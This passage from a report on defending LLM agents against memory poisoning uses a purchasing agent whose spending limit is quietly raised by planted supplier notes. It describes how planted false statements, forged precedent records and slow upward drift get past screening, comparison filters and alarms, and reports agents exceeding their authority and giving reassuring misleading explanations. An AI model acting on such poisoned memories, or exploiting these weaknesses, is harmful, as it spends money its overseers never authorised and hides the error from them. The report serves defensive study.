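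Reloading the official limit takes little effort and ensures that the correct figure is in the context. But the agent can still ignore it, and repeating the policy did not help the shop agents in *TACT-Bench*. The reloaded entry also has to list every valid exception, or it won't expose the pump note.

### Screening notes for false statements

Software can examine each statement before storing it, but it can detect little wrong with a plain lie. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested this on Aegis, a memory system that his company develops. He added false statements to a standard test of memory for long conversations. The statements were ordinary, such as the wrong number of playlists in a user's music account, and made up 1.2% of the stored material. They cut the agent's accuracy from 85% to 30%.

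Aegis's screening had caught 83% of hidden instructions in a separate test, but it refused none of the 360 false statements. Karunanidhi argues that a better filter would also fail, because it would need the right answer to detect a wrong one. Spending limits are an exception, because the company knows the correct limit and can compare any note about it with the official entry.

Aegis also ranks memories by adding a score for similarity to the question and a score for the trustworthiness of the source. At the default setting, a trusted source could offset a similarity gap of at most 0.175. The false statements had gained 0.32 in similarity by being worded like the questions, so the ranking had no detectable effect.

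A stronger setting raised accuracy from 32% to 70% in a test where most outside material was harmless. But when the correct answers came from outside, the ranking excluded them for all 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%. A purchasing agent would have this problem constantly, because prices and delivery dates come from suppliers. Karunanidhi suggests reserving a limited number of places for outside material, but has not built this. For a spending limit, it makes more sense to let the agent read suppliers' notes and restrict what those notes can authorise.

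### Comparing memories with each other

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looks for false memories by comparing them with related ones. The agent retrieves four memories and works out separately what each would lead it to do. A model then compares the four lines of reasoning and discards any that differ from the rest. The system stores the discarded reasoning as a lesson, which the agent consults before acting on a similar plan.

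Wei and colleagues report that A-MemGuard cut attack success by over 95%. That figure matches their retrieval-stage results for a health-records agent, where the share of attacks that got a planted memory through fell from 100% to about 2% or less. The share that changed the agent's final result fell less, from 100% to between 6% and 36%, depending on the model and search method. Against an attack like MINJA, which works through ordinary requests, success fell from about 67% to about 25%.

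The effect on normal work also varied. Accuracy on harmless health-record tasks rose by 1.3 points in one configuration and fell by 11.7 in another. All these tests used GPT-4o-mini or a small Llama model, so the rates may differ with current models.

The method assumes that most retrieved memories are genuine. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack designed to make that assumption false. The researchers planted forged records of the agent's own past decisions, then added more records that cited them as precedent, until most records supported the false version. The attacker needed permission to write to the memory, which an insider might have but a supplier normally would not.

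The table shows how often the attack succeeded against GPT-4o-mini, as a percentage of 50 trials. SENTINEL is the researchers' own filter, which looks for signs of forgery such as claims of more precedents than the memory contains.

| Agent | No defence | A-MemGuard | SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Question answering | 52 | 46 | 6 |
| Shopping | 48 | 38 | 0 |

SENTINEL also rejected none of 326 genuine records. But in a preliminary test, it gave no significant protection against an attacker who knew its patterns and reworded the forgeries. The zeros therefore show only that it recognises this attack's usual phrasing, not that it can recognise forged records in general.

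Comparison can also fail when there are too few records. *MemForm* (2026) uses an adapted version of A-MemGuard that skips the check when it has only one record. A single note about urgent pump parts might have nothing to contradict it. Even when the agent retrieves four notes, a supplier who had written for months could have planted all of them. *MemShield*, by Deshmukh and Das, examines the records' metadata instead, on the theory that coordinated false entries can be detected there. The metadata should at least show that ten clarifications from one supplier have the same source.

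### Authority that follows the source

A source label is useful only if it survives summarising. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes three ways to lose it: the agent rewrites a claim in its own words, a trusted tool repeats the claim, or several planted records appear to confirm one another. The paper's design fixes each record's authority when the software stores it, and anything derived from an untrusted record inherits the same low authority.

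An outsider's claim can then influence a payment or purchase only if two independent trusted sources support it or the user approves that exact action. Repeated messages from one supplier do not count as independent support.

Louck tested the design on eight models in 12 fields, including procurement. He reports that attacks disguising a record's origin succeeded up to 68% of the time against other defences but never against his, even when the attacker knew how it worked. This is a stronger test than the one SENTINEL passed, because rewording a claim doesn't change where it came from. Fan and colleagues' provenance-bound authorisation applies a similar principle.

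The result depends on correct labels. If an employee forwards a supplier's email, the software might label its contents as coming from a trusted user. Louck's design also lets an agent act on users' statements, which is too permissive for a spending limit because most employees have no right to change it. A company would need a separate authority level for the limit's owner. The design leaves ordinary answers largely unprotected, so an agent could still tell a colleague that the limit was $15,000 even if it couldn't act on that figure.

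### Testing the believed limit

Some false notes will get through, so the company also has to check which authorisation limits the agent is now applying. Reading its conversations one at a time may not reveal much. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that an attacker can plant a memory in one session and benefit from it in another, so neither session contains the whole attack.

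A tester can check for drift directly by opening a clean session, loading a copy of the agent's current memory, and asking the agent what is the largest purchase it may approve alone. Without the copy, an agent with only its system prompt would probably answer $10,000 and pass, even if its memory had drifted. The tester should also ask about several suppliers, kinds of goods, and exceptions, then compare the answers with the official entry. Afterwards, the software should delete the session so that the test doesn't create new memories.

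Geng and colleagues' results on stated beliefs and actions suggest that an agent can state its correct approval limit and still approve the wrong order. The tester should also replay a fixed set of orders with a dummy purchasing tool that records requests but buys nothing. The set might include laptops at $9,900 and $12,000, and urgent pump parts at $13,000. The pump order matters because a general question about the limit may not retrieve the pump note.

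Each order should run once with the agent's current memory and once with a copy known to be clean. If only the current memory leads to an improper approval, the cause is probably a stored note. If both lead to one, the fault may be in the prompt, a policy document or the model itself.

Each order needs several runs because the same model can answer differently each time. If a false note caused an improper approval in 20% of runs, a single run would have a 20% chance of detecting the problem, and ten independent runs would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Nobody appears to have published a trial of these tests on a procurement agent, so their detection rate in practice is unknown.

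Evidence from live orders accumulates more slowly. If the agent normally refers 3% of its orders to a person, a run of 100 orders with no referrals would happen by chance about 5% of the time, so it is a reason to test the agent but not proof of manipulation. A cluster of approvals just below $10,000 could come from order splitting or from a popular machine that costs $9,800.

If an authorisation check enforces the limit, the company should count the orders that the agent refers separately from those that the check stops. An agent that has come to apply a $15,000 limit will no longer refer a $12,000 order, so the check will have to stop it. The total number of referrals might stay the same, but more of them would come from the check.

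### Choosing the baseline

An alarm can miss a slow change completely if it compares each value with the previous one. Suppose the agent's believed limit starts at the official $10,000 and rises by 15% at each step. After *n* steps it is:

believed limit = $10,000 × 1.15ⁿ

| Step | Believed limit | Rise since previous step | Rise over official limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $11,500 | 15% | 15% |
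| 2 | $13,225 | 15% | 32% |
| 10 | $40,456 | 15% | 305% |
| 28 | $500,656 | 15% | 4,907% |

An alarm set to sound when the stored limit rises 20% above its previous value never sounds, even though the limit passes $500,000 after 28 steps. If the alarm compares the stored limit with the official limit instead, it sounds at step two. At slightly more than one step a day, 28 steps would take about three weeks, but nobody knows whether the reported three-week case involved steps of this kind.

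Comparing the limit with last month's average would have a similar weakness, because the average rises during the attack. Even with the official $10,000 limit as the baseline, a 20% margin would let an attacker raise the limit to $11,900 undetected. A check on the limit needs no margin, since any figure other than $10,000 is wrong. Margins are more suitable for measures that vary naturally, such as the average order value.

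### Good scores during unsafe behaviour

A manipulated agent may still appear to do its job as well as before. In *AgentDrift*, Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026) found that financial advice could become less safe without any clear fall in its usual quality score. They replayed real advisory conversations with ten users, each with 23 decisions, through seven models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They tested each model once with correct market data and once with corrupted data.

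The corrupted data made risky shares look safe and safe ones look risky, and included misleading headlines. Wu and colleagues scored each list of recommendations by how well it matched an expert ranking. They separately counted the turns in which an agent recommended at least one product that was too risky for the user.

With corrupted data, the models' quality scores averaged between 99% and 125% of their original values. But the models recommended an unsuitable product in 65% to 93% of turns, compared with 46% to 78% with correct data. The quality score didn't reflect this change because some safe and risky shares had similar marks in the expert ranking. When the researchers gave no credit for unsuitable products, the models kept only 51% to 74% of their score.

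The high rate with correct data is partly due to the choice of only ten shares. "Drift" here means a difference from the clean run, not a gradual change. In 69 of 70 pairings of user and model, the first unsuitable recommendation came in the first turn, and most of these recommendations came directly from the false data, without any change to memory. The study is therefore good evidence about choosing a measure, but not about how slowly an attacker can change an agent.

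A purchasing agent with a false authorisation limit could still complete its orders quickly and at good prices. Its monthly report needs a separate count of approvals above the official limit, because an average of safety, speed and savings scores could hide them.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the clean conversations as a control, the models they reached through online services gave recommendations that differed by 0.174 to 0.230, on a scale where 0 means identical. Misleading headlines alone produced a difference of 0.176 in Claude's recommendations, which the researchers consider significant, but two clean runs differed by about as much. A test that replays orders should therefore count specific violations, such as a $12,000 approval, and not every change in the agent's answers.

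### False alarms and agents' explanations

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms if manipulation is rare. Suppose one test in 1,000 involves a manipulated agent, and the test catches 90% of these but also wrongly flags 1% of normal agents. In 100,000 tests, it would raise 90 true alarms and 999 false ones, so only about one alarm in 12 would be real. Requiring a second positive result would raise the share of real alarms to nearly nine in ten if the two results were independent, but a harmless quirk that causes one false positive might well cause the second.

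Filters that judge whether a memory looks suspicious can be especially unreliable. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four memory defences on ordinary conversations with no attacker. In one, a model judged each retrieved memory without seeing the question or the original conversation. It removed only 2.2% of the memories it judged, but because it judged ten for each question, 14.9% of questions lost at least one. A blind audit of 50 sampled removals found a reason in the memory's content for only two.

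Bhowmik detected no effect on answer accuracy, although the test could have missed a loss of a few points. A similar error in purchasing might remove a note that a supplier had sent faulty parts. It is safer for such a filter to flag a memory for review than to delete it, and to block automatically only where the company knows the correct answer, as it does for the authorisation limit.

An agent's explanation is weak evidence of whether an alarm is real, because the model writes it from the same context that led to the order. Schneider warns that an agent may justify its behaviour with what it has wrongly learned. In 1,563 turns with corrupted data in the *AgentDrift* tests, no agent explicitly questioned the data's reliability, and the agents often described risky shares in reassuring terms.

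The agent's explanation can still help an investigator find the record the agent relied on. If the agent cites an approved exception for pump parts, staff should check the official entry for that exception, however convincing the agent sounds.

### Recovery

Once a test confirms that the believed limit is wrong, the company should freeze the agent's spending by revoking its credentials or setting its enforced limit to zero. Telling the agent to stop buying would leave the decision to the misled model. Schneider also recommends isolating the agent so that it can't pass false memories to others. Before changing anything, staff should save a copy of the memory and logs, since deleting the false note would also destroy evidence.

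The company next needs to find out when the memory changed. If it keeps daily copies, it can run the test orders on the middle copy, then on the middle copy of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Five rounds of testing can narrow 32 days to one, provided the false belief persisted once it had formed. The company needs to keep copies for at least as long as the agent keeps notes, or it may have no copy from before the change.

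Staff then have to trace the false record and everything the agent derived from it. Deleting the supplier's email would leave the note about urgent parts in place, and a later summary might remain even after the note is deleted. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a memory that signs each record and maps which earlier memories influenced it. Staff could follow this map from the email to the latest summary. The map relies partly on a model's judgement and may miss some links, so staff should also search for other notes about limits or exceptions.

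Schneider says that without records of where notes came from, it may be impossible to tell which email caused the problem. The company would then have to restore an old copy of the memory or start with an empty one.

Restoring a clean copy also removes anything valid the agent has learned since. Staff can add back completed orders and delivery dates from the purchasing system, but should not have the agent reread its mail to recover them, because it might write the same false note again. They should also correct any policy document that contains the false limit, then repeat the limit questions and test orders before letting the agent spend.

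Finally, the company has to review the orders approved since the false record first entered memory, which may have happened weeks before the alarm. The review should include orders above the official limit, groups of smaller orders from the same supplier, and purchases by other agents that read the same notes. Staff can hold unpaid invoices and try to cancel goods that haven't arrived. If the company keeps an order, someone with the authority to approve it should record that decision as a one-time exception.
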